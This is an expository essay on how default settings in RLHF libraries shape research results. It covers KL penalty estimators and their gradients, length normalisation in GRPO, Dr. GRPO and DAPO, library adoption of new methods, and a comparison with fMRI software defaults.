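A relative improvement of 19 percent would raise a score of 50 to about 59.5. K1 in the reward did better with both models, but Qwen gained more on the unfamiliar subjects and Llama more on mathematics. Only the Qwen result suggests that the correct gradient mainly helps a model apply its training to unfamiliar subjects.

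A further experiment strengthens the case that the gradient is responsible. When K3 is in both the reward and the loss, the two errors cancel. In the two-option example, −0.078 and 0.300 add up to the correct value, 0.222. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way at a β of 0.1, and also with K1 in both places. Both versions did about as well as K1 in the reward alone, and all three outperformed K3 in the loss alone.

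One remaining weakness is that the comparisons hold β equal, which doesn't make the restraint on the policy equal. In the two-option example, K3 in the loss pulls the policy back about 35 percent harder than the correct gradient. Since a weaker penalty gave better results in these runs, part of K3's disadvantage may come from restraining the policy too strongly. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at the same divergence and found almost no difference. They also measured reward during training, whereas Shah and colleagues measured performance on separate tests.

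The same pattern appeared when an outdated copy of the policy generated the responses. Of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilized asynchronous training, and K1 in the reward again produced the final model that did better on mathematics. None of the four has exactly the right gradient in that setting.

### The case for leaving the penalty in the loss

Zhang and Ba accept the mathematics but recommend a different approach. They argue that, for long reasoning, penalizing each token for everything that follows it is a disadvantage, even though the objective requires it. The token "Wait" would be penalized for hundreds of later tokens, most of which depend on many other choices. If the reward is reliable, they prefer to penalize each token separately, in the loss.

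They tested this with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to answer questions using a search engine. With ordinary GRPO, the model answered an average of 31.2 percent of questions correctly across seven test sets. Using a moving average of the policy's recent weights as the reference model raised this to 34.8 percent. WARP, an earlier method that also uses a moving average but penalises the response as a whole, reached 10.6 percent. WARP differs in other ways too, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, so their preference for putting the penalty in the reward might not hold for much longer reasoning.

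Zhang and Ba also found that the forward divergence can be the better choice. They computed the divergence exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and estimated the rest, which made both versions much less noisy. The policy trained with the forward version answered 42.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 36.4 percent for the intended version. The forward version also kept the policy's choices more varied. When Zhang and Ba added a term that spreads probability to less likely tokens, the intended version reached 42.5 percent. The accidental change of direction in GRPO may therefore have helped some users, although a developer who wants more variety could add such a term instead.

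According to Pan, a developer of NeMo-RL, Nvidia's library, implemented Tang and Munos's correction as an option in June 2025, but withdrew it because experiments with it showed no gain. If those runs stayed close to the reference model, this is what we would expect from Tang and Munos's own test on mathematics. About a year later, another developer changed the KL gradient code to make the correction standard for every run with a penalty. Pan records this as a fix and doesn't mention better results. The change is justified even without them, because a user who sets β expects the penalty in the printed objective.

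### Corrections that keep the penalty in the loss

A developer can correct the gradient for each token while keeping the penalty in the loss, for example by using a third estimate, K2, which is half the square of log r. Its value is wrong on average (0.172 instead of 0.193 in the two-option example), but its gradient in the loss is exactly right (0.222). Tang and Munos showed this, and *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) proves that K2 in the loss and K1 in the reward have equivalent gradients when the current policy generated the responses.

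Another way to correct the gradient is to multiply K3 by ρ, the ratio of new to old probability that PPO clips. At the first update ρ is 1, so the value of the penalty doesn't change, but differentiating ρ adds the missing part of the gradient. DeepSeek used this correction for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The ratio also corrects for outdated responses. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it and has 0.05 now, it appears in the batch twice as often as it would under the current policy, so the ratio halves its weight. GRPO's original penalty lacks this weight. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* identifies and corrects the omission. Even without asynchronous training, responses become outdated when PPO or GRPO makes several updates on each batch.

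### What the libraries do now

TRL's GRPO trainer computes a KL penalty only if the user sets a positive β. When it does, it applies DeepSeek's correction by default, as Pan reports. A user who follows an older GRPO recipe with a positive β may therefore train with a different penalty from the one the recipe's creators used.

The default in verl is still K3 without a correction. verl's *Config Explanation* lists it as "low_var_kl", for low variance, with the comment "for grpo". Users can apply the correction by adding a plus sign to the estimate's name. With "k3+", verl reports the value of K3 but trains with the gradient of K2. The developers explain in a code comment that the expected gradients of K1 and K3 are not the gradient of the KL divergence, but they leave the choice to the user. They also state in the comments that they copied the function for these estimates from TRL's PPO trainer,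 which is much firmer evidence of inheritance than matching numbers.

The same function has a hidden default that caps K3 at 10. An uncorrected penalty in the loss has no gradient above the cap. A token reaches the cap when its probability under the reference model is about 14 times its probability under the policy. The policy rarely samples such tokens, but when it does, that penalty no longer pulls it back towards the reference model.

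OpenRLHF gives its users firmer guidance. It puts the penalty in the reward by default, and OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* calls K1 the only sensible choice there. For a penalty in the loss, the guide recommends K2 or K3. The trainer warns users who choose other pairings, including the two that became unstable in Shah and colleagues' experiments. The guide pairs GRPO with K3, but its recipe for verifiable rewards uses K2 with a coefficient of only 0.00001.

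Someone who turns on GRPO's penalty with a β of 0.001 and changes nothing else therefore trains with the forward divergence in verl and with a corrected gradient in TRL or NeMo-RL. Readers can't tell from a published β which of the two a study used, and for TRL and NeMo-RL they would also need the version number.

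## Dividing the loss by response length

PPO and GRPO compute a loss at every token, and the code has to combine these losses into one number before updating the policy. The PPO objective sums them, but many open-source implementations averaged them over each response's tokens instead. A small helper function did the division, so a user who read only the settings would not have known about it. Dividing by length makes training discourage long wrong answers less than short ones, and it complicated one of the best-known findings about reasoning models.

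### Summing and averaging

The objective uses a sum because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. To increase the average reward, training moves the policy along this gradient, where A is the advantage of the response y:

gradient = E[ A · Σ_t ∇log π(y_t) ]

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and conclude that response length does not belong in it. Averaging divides the sum by the length |y|, which has the same effect as replacing the advantage A with A/|y|. The table shows the result for four answers to a mathematics problem.

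| Answer | Advantage | Weight of each token, sum | Weight of each token, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +1 | +0.001 |

When one response is ten times as long as another, averaging the loss over each response's tokens gives each token in the longer one a tenth of the weight. The policy's wrong answers tend to get longer because long ones are penalised less per token. Among correct answers, averaging favours brevity, since it reinforces each token of a short answer more strongly.

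Summing the loss over a response's tokens treats the response as one outcome, because it multiplies the response's whole log-probability by the advantage once. Lambert notes that averaging within each response seems natural because people care about outcomes, not individual tokens, but that reason applies to the sum too. The long answer has more total weight in the sum only because it has more tokens whose probabilities have to change.

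### Five codebases and a guess about pretraining

GRPO's published formula includes the division by response length, but in PPO the division was only in the code. Liu and colleagues checked the PPO loss in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and two projects that had tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. To their surprise, all five divided the loss by response length. They add that this mismatch between formula and code predates the GRPO paper, so the PPO implementations can't have copied it from there.

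Liu and colleagues suspect that dividing the loss by response length came from pretraining code. In pretraining, developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, say 4,096 tokens, and average the loss over each block. This helps numerical stability and does no harm, since every block has the same divisor. In reinforcement learning, the same averaging divides by the length of the response, which varies. The explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues present it as speculation and don't trace the code's history.

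The five implementations may not all have had the problem to the same degree. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, report that verl's default GRPO loss already lacked the per-response division when they adapted it. Liu and colleagues were describing the PPO loss, so the two statements could both be true. It is also possible that verl averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch. Liu and colleagues would still count this as biased, because the divisor depends on response length, but it gives every token in the batch the same weight, so it doesn't favour a long wrong answer over a short one in the same batch.

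### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides the summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the policy may generate. A constant divisor only rescales the whole update, so it cannot favour one length over another.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The standard deviation is 0.24 when one answer in 16 is correct and 0.5 when half are correct, so the division roughly doubles the relative weight of the harder question.

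To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on competition mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. In both runs, responses first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, the GRPO model's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's, and the two models were about equally accurate. A comparison on a three-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar difference in length.

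The correction therefore removed much of the late growth, which had brought little extra reward, and left the early growth that accompanied learning. Liu and colleagues show this in curves but don't calculate each part's share of the total growth. Dr. GRPO also removes two divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length divisor. Dividing by the standard deviation could have contributed to the growth, since it puts more weight on hard questions, which tend to need longer answers.

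### Longer responses as a sign of reasoning

The result matters because many researchers had treated growing responses as evidence of emerging reasoning. If the loss favours long wrong answers, some of that growth comes from the loss instead. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and its responses grew steadily throughout training. The model also began to reconsider its own steps, which made it natural to read the growth as longer reasoning.

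Liu and colleagues found length normalisation in the code of both SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Both projects used PPO, whose objective doesn't divide by length, and also saw responses grow, which had seemed to show that the growth didn't depend on GRPO's formula. The replications were therefore less independent of the suspected cause than they appeared. Any study that inferred better reasoning from longer responses had assumed, without checking, that the division wasn't causing the growth.

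This doesn't mean that the growth was mostly an artefact. Liu and colleagues also measured the length of responses from R1-Zero and its base model to 500 mathematics questions. The table gives the averages in characters, excluding responses that hit the length limit.

| | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

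The length bias should lengthen wrong answers and shorten correct ones, but here both grew by about the same factor. The bias is therefore unlikely to fully explain the increase in R1-Zero's response length. The comparison is imperfect because training also turned many wrong answers into correct ones, which probably moved harder questions with longer solutions into the correct group. Learning to write longer wrong answers could also lengthen correct ones, since the same network produces both.

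Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence that responses can grow without the per-response division. They trained ten base models from several families with a version of GRPO that averages over all tokens, and responses grew noticeably longer for nine of them. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200, while its average score on mathematics tests rose from 11.3 to 29.2. They didn't run the same experiment with the division, so their results don't show how much length it would have added.

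They also used GPT-4o to check the longer responses for behaviours such as verifying a result or abandoning a failed approach. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, verification and backtracking rose from almost no responses to about 50 percent. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, responses grew but the frequency of these behaviours hardly changed, because they were already common before training. An older 7-billion-parameter Mistral model often reached the length limit while writing gibberish in several languages. A chart of average length would show growth in all three cases, so researchers also have to read or classify the responses before claiming that reasoning has emerged.

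More self-reflection does not necessarily mean better answers. Liu and colleagues looked at questions where R1-Zero reconsidered its work in only some of its responses. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. They also found reflective phrases in the base model's responses, before any reinforcement learning.

### A constant divisor or a token average

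DAPO, which came out in the same month as Dr. GRPO, instead adds up the losses of all the tokens in a group of responses and divides by the total number of tokens. Every token gets the same weight, whichever answer it belongs to. For the four answers in the first table, the divisor is 2,200. As Hugging Face summarises the argument, GRPO's original loss under-penalises long responses, which leads to poorer outputs when a model reasons at length.

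The token average and the constant divisor both give equal weight to every token in the four answers, but the token average's divisor changes from one group to the next. If the answers to another question are twice as long, the divisor doubles and each token counts half as much. Hugging Face's documentation therefore describes DAPO's formula as reducing the length bias without fully removing it.

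Later critics object that both methods give every token equal weight, which makes an answer's total weight proportional to its length. Wrong answers are usually longer, and at R1-Zero's average lengths, a wrong answer would have about 65 percent more total weight than a correct one with an equally large advantage. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as a systematic negative bias in DAPO and rescales the advantages so that they sum to zero over all tokens rather than over responses.

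Whether this is a bias depends on the standard of comparison. The sum in the PPO objective also gives long answers more total weight, and its gradient is correct on average. But each update uses only a few responses, so a few very long ones can dominate it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes gradients noisier. A developer may reasonably accept some bias for steadier training.

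Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, compared the averages by training two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems, changing only how the code combined the token losses. They also tested their own compromise, which averages the token losses separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers of each kind. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics and coding tests at the end of training.

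| Model and training data | Average per response | Average over all tokens | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

GRPO's original rule, the per-response average, finished ahead of the token average in three of the four settings. The token average had the higher peak accuracy in three of the four, so it seems to have reached slightly better results and then lost them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the token average works better when response lengths vary a lot, and the per-response average when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. This fits the lengths they recorded for the two models, but two models are limited evidence for such a rule.

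Most of the gaps are only one to three percentage points. The experiments didn't include a constant divisor, because the researchers grouped Dr. GRPO with the token average. Together with the unchanged accuracy in Liu and colleagues' test, these results suggest that the choice of divisor affects answer length and training stability more than how many problems a model can solve.

### Current settings

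TRL made DAPO's token average the default for its GRPO trainer in August 2025, according to Pan. Of the 37 adopted methods Pan counts, it appears to be the only unconditional default. TRL had already dropped the per-response average, so the change was limited. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user identifies the earlier default as "bnpo", another kind of token average.

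The two averages differ when training runs on several processors. According to Swift's *Loss Types*, DAPO divides by the number of tokens across all processors, whereas BNPO divides by the number on each one. If one processor holds 1,000 tokens and another holds 10,000, BNPO gives each token on the first ten times as much weight as a token on the second. If every processor handles one response at a time, BNPO's average is the same as the per-response average, and the original length bias returns in full.

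Researchers can accidentally make their results depend on the local batch size. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, adopts the token average to correct the length bias. It notes that its code averages over the local batch only, so the results vary slightly with the local batch size even when the total batch size stays the same. Few papers report the local batch size, because it usually depends on the memory of the researchers' hardware.

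With its current defaults, TRL's GRPO trainer therefore doesn't use the loss in the original GRPO paper. To reproduce that loss, the user has to set the loss type to "grpo", as Hugging Face does in its list of settings for particular papers. TRL also offers Dr. GRPO's constant divisor, but by default it still divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a user who wants all of Liu and colleagues' correction has to change two settings.

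Other libraries have moved in the same direction. Huang, Zeng and colleagues describe the token average as verl's default. Pan found Dr. GRPO in six of seven libraries and the token average in five, and PyTorch's reinforcement learning library has a named setting for combining token losses. The default, once hidden, is now mostly visible. Pan also compared 13 widely adopted methods across 13 technical reports on large open models. Three reports state that they used a token average, more than for any other method.

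## How defaults reach newcomers' research

Newcomers usually get a library's settings from a working example. They copy it, change the model and dataset, and leave the rest unchanged. Tutorials for TRL and trlX mostly explain what a setting does, but not why it has the value shown. Newcomers also inherit defaults from tools built on top of a library, or from the library's choice of which methods to include.

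### Example commands and tutorials

A library's examples can differ from its defaults. The first command on TRL's PPO page, which Hugging Face offers as a way to check that the trainer runs, makes one pass over each batch, while the default is four. The command for the summarisation benchmark, further down the page, doesn't change the default. A student who builds a project on the first command therefore trains with a setting from a quick check. The page doesn't give a reason for either number.

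The trlX summarisation guide on Weights & Biases covers all three steps of RLHF and prints much of the code. It explains the KL penalty by noting that training is noisy, especially at the start, and can move the policy out of the range where the reward is valid. It leaves the value of β to the accompanying scripts. It presents the Bradley–Terry loss as the loss function, without a reason or an alternative.

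The guide also says that it normalises the rewards because the raw scores vary a lot. Its code subtracts the score of the human-written summary of the same post, whereas Huang and colleagues subtract one constant from every score. Neither choice changes which policy is best, but the trlX version needs a human-written answer to every training prompt, which a newcomer with a different task may not have.

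According to a comment in the reward-model code, only the last value before the padding affects training. But the code below it averages the loss over many positions, up to the end of the longer summary, so the average includes padding from the shorter one. If one summary ends ten tokens before the other, the last ten comparisons compare padding with real text. A student who relied on the comment to describe the method would report a different loss from the one used in training.

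Both this code and Hugging Face's PPO example for TRL 0.11.0 contain a line that makes the end-of-text token also serve as the padding token. Neither explains the line or mentions the risk that Huang and colleagues warn about, so a student who copies the line into another script cannot tell from either example that it was a choice.

The code in an undated course from Codefinity, a commercial site that teaches programming, sets β to 0.2, the default in TRL's older PPO trainer. The course explains that the penalty guards against reward hacking, and a comment adds that β controls its strength, but the course doesn't explain the choice of 0.2.

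### A configuration that outlived its trainer

Hugging Face removed the older PPO trainer in TRL 0.12.0 and gave the replacement the same name. Haggai Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still has an example that uses the old interface, although it was published in June 2026, three months after TRL reached version 1.0. The table compares this example with the two trainers.

| | Guide, 2026 | TRL 0.11.0 default | TRL 1.9.0 default |
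|---|---|---|---|
| Starting β | init_kl_coef = 0.05 | init_kl_coef = 0.2 | kl_coef = 0.05 |
| Target for the controller | target_kl = 6 | target = 6 | No controller |
| Passes over each batch | ppo_epochs = 4 | ppo_epochs = 4 | num_ppo_epochs = 4 |
| GAE λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value coefficient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 1.5e-6 | 1.41e-5 | 3e-6 |
| Reward whitening | On | Off | Off |
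| How training runs | A loop that calls step() | A loop that calls step() | One call to train() |

Version 0.11.0 accepts every setting in the example. The current trainer has no step() method and doesn't accept three of the setting names, so the code won't run on it, but most of the example's numbers are still the defaults.

A reader who gets an error can install the old version or translate the names for the new one, but the two repairs lead to different training. In the old version, β starts at 0.05 and the controller adjusts it to keep the divergence near 6, while in the new version β stays at 0.05. A paper that reported only "β = 0.05" could describe either run.

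In the old trainer, `target` sets the controller's target, while `target_kl` belongs to an early-stopping rule that is off by default. The two settings have the same default value, and Roitman labels `target_kl` as the controller's target. A reader who lowered `target_kl` from 6 to 4 to keep the policy closer to the reference model would change nothing unless early stopping was on.

The example also turns on reward whitening, with a comment that describes it as normalising the advantages, which is a different operation.

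The guide's table of critical PPO settings describes what goes wrong when a setting is too low or too high. If β is too low, the policy hacks the reward, and if it is too high, the policy stays stuck at the fine-tuned model. This helps with tuning but doesn't explain why β should be 0.05. The table omits λ, which determined the outcome of DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO, although an earlier chapter of the guide has a section on tuning it.

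The code in the DPO chapter uses the usual β of 0.1, but Roitman wrongly writes that a large β makes the policy move aggressively and a small one keeps it close to the reference model. The derivation of DPO implies the opposite, so a reader who followed this explanation and lowered β to correct a policy that had drifted too far would make the drift worse. Roitman departs from one default and explains why, training for one pass over the data instead of TRL's three because DPO overfits quickly.

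### Recipes that fill gaps with defaults

TRL's list of settings for particular papers often protects newcomers from unsuitable defaults. In the DAPO entry, Hugging Face cites the relevant section of the paper beside most of the numbers. But the entry for the original GRPO paper contains settings from a different paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, including a clip range of 10. With that value, a token's probability can grow to 11 times its previous value before clipping takes effect, compared with 1.2 times at the usual 0.2. A comment explains the substitution, but a student who copied only the numbers would think they came from the original GRPO experiments.

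XPO is an online relative of DPO that adds a bonus for exploration. Its paper does not specify values for the method's two coefficients, so Hugging Face fills in TRL's defaults, including a β of 0.1, and labels them as defaults. If a student then writes that the baseline used "the settings for the XPO paper", readers will mistake the library's defaults for choices by XPO's inventors.

Coding agents may become another route by which defaults reach newcomers' research. Hugging Face notes that users can also read the listed papers from the terminal, which is especially convenient for coding agents. It plans to add training warnings to future versions of TRL that a beginner can act on and an agent can parse. One sample warning suggests a lower learning rate because the probability ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in 43 percent of updates. That range comes from the default clip range of 0.2,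 so the default would also affect the advice on how to fix a run.

### Tools built on TRL

Some newcomers use TRL without choosing it. Unsloth and Axolotl, two fine-tuning tools with thousands of users between them, build directly on TRL's trainers. Hugging Face reports that a breaking change in TRL spread to both tools at once, and gives a shifted default as an example of such a change. LLaMA-Factory also takes its PPO trainer and several preference methods from TRL. OpenPipe's ART adds another layer, since according to Pan it trains through Unsloth and TRL. Swift's reinforcement learning trainers are also built on TRL, which probably explains why its PPO settings have the same names and values as TRL's.

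A default can also spread without its original reason. TRL and Unsloth both set GRPO's KL coefficient to zero. TRL's documentation cites studies of problems with checkable answers, while Unsloth's mentions only the memory saved. A user who trains against a learned reward model would find the memory saving just as convincing, but the studies don't cover that case.

Developers of a tool built on TRL can also stop a changed default from reaching their users by writing a number into the tool's own configuration. If they leave the setting blank, users get the new value when they upgrade, possibly halfway through a project. A paper that gives only the tool's name and version may therefore not identify the run's settings.

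### Which methods get into a library

Newcomers are also unlikely to try a method that no library contains. Pan measured how often new methods were added to seven libraries: TRL, verl, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL. Pan selected 6,939 preprints from January 2025 to June 2026 whose titles or abstracts mention both language models and reinforcement learning. Of these, 1,598 were labeled as proposing a general training method, based on their titles and abstracts. A manual review of 200 papers matched the labels for 188.

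Pan then traced the algorithm options in each library through the history of its code. Because libraries name the same method differently, Pan matched each option to a catalogue of 65 methods. A search for citations in the code found nine general methods that the tracing had missed.

Only 37 of the 1,598 papers (2.3 percent) had a method implemented in at least one library, and seven had one implemented in three or more. Over five quarters, the number of new papers per quarter grew from 72 to 386, while the number whose method entered a library within 180 days stayed between five and seven. When libraries do adopt a method, they do so quickly, after a median of about 30 days. TRL added GSPO three days after the paper appeared. Of the 43 other papers that proposed general methods that month, two had a method implemented in at least one of the libraries by October 2026.

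The paper that supplied an unconditional default is presumably DAPO, since Pan traces both TRL's token average and its zero KL coefficient to it. Two of a newcomer's GRPO settings therefore come from a single study of mathematical reasoning.

Other methods are conditional defaults, which switch on when the user enables something else. If a TRL user turns on vLLM to generate responses faster, the trainer also weights its updates by the ratio of the probability computed by the training code to the one computed by vLLM. These probabilities can differ even when the model weights are identical, so the correction is sensible. But a student who turns on vLLM to save time may not realize that doing so also changes the loss.

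To see what kind of method gets in, Pan compared 31 included methods from 2025 with 150 others from the same quarters.

| | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on a policy of at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Changes a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Adds a training stage or model | 26% | 53% |
| First version of the paper links training code | 44% | 44% |

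The first two differences persist when Pan leaves out papers from companies that maintain one of the libraries. But they are associations in a small sample, and don't show that testing a method on a large model makes a library more likely to adopt it. Libraries also adopted a larger share of the methods for clipping, loss averaging or correcting outdated responses (10 of 187) than of those for choosing which responses to train on or crediting individual steps (4 of 554). A newcomer who explores a library's options will therefore mostly adjust an existing loss, often with methods tested on models much larger than a student can train.

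Pan found almost no evidence in the libraries' public discussions that maintainers had examined the missing methods and rejected them. Of the 1,561 methods that no library included, 1,500 had no discussion that linked to the paper or gave its identifier or title. Maintainers declined or redirected proposals for only 12. Of 28 proposed code changes, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and 13 of those had no reply from anyone who had previously merged code in that library. Maintainers may have considered more methods in private conversations, which leave no public record.

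Yuan and colleagues showed in early 2025 that PPO can fail on long reasoning when the value model trains with λ = 0.95, an old default. Their fix was to give the value model a separate λ, and a request to add this to verl was still under discussion in October 2026. VAPO, the follow-up that includes the same fix, reached NeMo-RL in June 2026, 14 months after its paper, and Pan lists it in none of the other six libraries. The evidence against the default had been public for more than a year, but most newcomers would have had to write the fix themselves.

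### How often newcomers keep a default

Pan stresses that a method's inclusion in a library doesn't show how much people use it. The study covers only what is in the code, not how often anyone runs it or what results they get. A method in all seven libraries could have few users, and a researcher can use a missing method by writing it from scratch.

Some researchers report relying on defaults, as Ziegler, Gao, Rafailov and their colleagues did for some of their PPO settings or runs. They were experienced and knew what they had left unchanged. A newcomer who keeps a default without noticing can't report it, so published statements probably miss the cases that matter most here.

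Public complaints don't supply the missing evidence. Pan used keywords to screen 7,075 issues and discussions from the seven libraries and found 48 that reported a training failure. Of these, 23 described training that collapsed or diverged without a named cause, five described a drift in response length, and three described a growing KL penalty. Users probably never post about many of the failures they meet. A poor default may also cause no visible failure for them to report, even if it makes a run rank two methods in the wrong order.

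Developers' choices in the reports on large models also show little about a student who starts from TRL's examples. Of the 13 reports that Pan read, four name one of the seven libraries, and most of the others describe training on in-house systems.

The individual cases show that researchers rely on defaults, and the copied examples show how a newcomer could do so unknowingly. This evidence does not establish what share of newcomers' papers leave an RLHF default unchanged.

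An audit could estimate the share by comparing the settings in a sample of papers with the defaults of the library version each one used, and checking whether the researchers varied those settings or gave a reason for them. A match alone would not show that the default influenced the researchers, because libraries also base defaults on what users already do. In TRL 0.12.0, for example, Hugging Face made "text" the default name for a dataset's text column because many users already called it that. An audit would also need the code, since papers often omit the relevant settings. In both of Pan's groups, only 44 percent of papers linked their training code in the first version, even though they proposed new training methods, for which readers have the most reason to ask for code.

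## Whether relying on defaults is a fault

Some defaults have distorted results, but that alone doesn't make it wrong to rely on them. The argument against relying on defaults has four premises:

1. Defaults carry assumptions about the data, the model or the task.
2. Users often don't see these assumptions.
3. Results depend on them.
4. Studies that share a default therefore share its errors, and repeating a study with the same code can't reveal them.

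Each of the four premises is true of only some defaults. Even when all four are true, whether the researcher is at fault depends on what they could have done instead.

### How assumptions travel with tools

Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, argued that psychologists' tools for analysing data shaped their theories of the mind. After statistics became standard in psychology, researchers began to describe the mind as a statistician. One theory, for example, holds that people work out the causes of events much as an experimenter does with analysis of variance, a method for separating sources of variation in data. In *How to Explain Behavior?*, Gigerenzer also includes computers among these tools.

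The Bradley–Terry model may have had a similar history. It began as a way to rank competitors and is now often treated as an account of what people want. The parallel is only suggestive, because Gigerenzer's argument concerns where theories come from. A theory borrowed from a tool can still be right, so its origin is a reason to test it rather than reject it.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists learn gives a reason not to blame users for missing such assumptions. In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn called the solved problems from which students learn a science "exemplars". A physics student learns what force means largely by solving problems about inclined planes and pendulums, then treating new problems as similar. Scientists can share exemplars without stating the rules behind them. On this view, a newcomer who learns RLHF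 from a working script is learning in the usual way. But Kuhn's students have to work through the solutions themselves, whereas a trainer class runs the training in a single call, so its user can finish many runs without finding out where the code reads the reward.

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura examined how a theory and a set of techniques can spread together. The theory held that cancer begins with changes to certain genes, and the techniques were those of recombinant DNA. Together they formed a "standardized" package that many laboratories could adopt, and this connected different lines of research and helped the field grow quickly. An RLHF library similarly combines a theory of preferences with procedures that run in much the same way everywhere. Fujimura's study explains the field's growth but doesn't show that the package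 misled anyone. It supports the premise that researchers adopt assumptions along with tools, but also the defence that shared tools let them build on one another's work.

### Results that changed with the code

Reinforcement learning researchers had evidence that code affects results before the RLHF libraries existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran several public implementations of the same algorithms with the same settings and got very different performance. They also took ten runs that differed only in random seed, split them into two groups of five, and found that the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Researchers who compare two codebases with a few runs each can therefore mistake chance for an effect of the code.

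*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why PPO outperformed its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Besides clipping, the algorithm's central idea, PPO's code included details such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. The researchers added these details to TRPO and removed them from PPO, and found that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage. A researcher who had compared only the standard implementations would have credited clipping instead.

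Both studies used simulated robots and networks that started from random weights, so their numbers don't carry over to RLHF. Pan points to similar cases in other fields. In recommender systems and in metric learning, which trains models to judge similarity, many reported improvements disappeared when researchers compared the methods carefully. But some details make no difference, such as the gradient clipping and averaging in the comparison of PPO implementations described earlier.

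### False positives in brain imaging

The clearest measurements of how a default can affect a whole literature come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records brain activity in tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Testing every voxel separately produces many false alarms, and strict corrections for this miss real effects, so most researchers test clusters of neighbouring voxels instead. The software keeps the voxels that pass a cutoff, called the cluster-defining threshold, and then checks whether any cluster of them is larger than expected by chance.

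Among the three main software packages, SPM's default for this threshold was 0.001, FSL's was the more lenient 0.01, and AFNI had none. Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014), in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, surveyed 814 studies from 2010 and 2011 and found that the software's default influenced researchers' choice of threshold more than any other factor. The table gives percentages calculated from the survey counts in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016).

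| Threshold | SPM users (default 0.001) | FSL users (default 0.01) | AFNI users (no default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.01 | 3% | 13% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 65% | 16% |
| 0.005 | 16% | 1% | 42% |
| 0.001 | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| Below 0.001 | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Number of studies | 298 | 68 | 57 |

Different kinds of researchers may prefer different packages, which could explain part of this pattern. But about two thirds of SPM and FSL users chose exactly their package's default, while AFNI users, who had no default, made much more varied choices.

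Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson then measured how the thresholds affected the error rate, in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took public scans of healthy people at rest, drew random groups, and analysed the scans as if the people had performed a task. Some analyses looked for activity within one group and others for a difference between two groups. Since there was no task and no real difference between the groups, any significant cluster was a false positive. They ran 3 million of these analyses with the software set to allow a 5 percent chance of a false cluster anywhere in the brain.

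With a threshold of 0.01, the actual chance could be 50 percent or more. With 0.001 it was much lower, though almost always above 5 percent. The main cause was the formula for how large clusters can get by chance. It assumes that the similarity between voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian curve, but in real scans it extends further, so chance produces larger clusters than predicted. This mismatch matters most for large clusters, which the lenient threshold produces. FSL's default therefore exposed its users to an error that SPM's default kept small, although both packages relied on the same theory.

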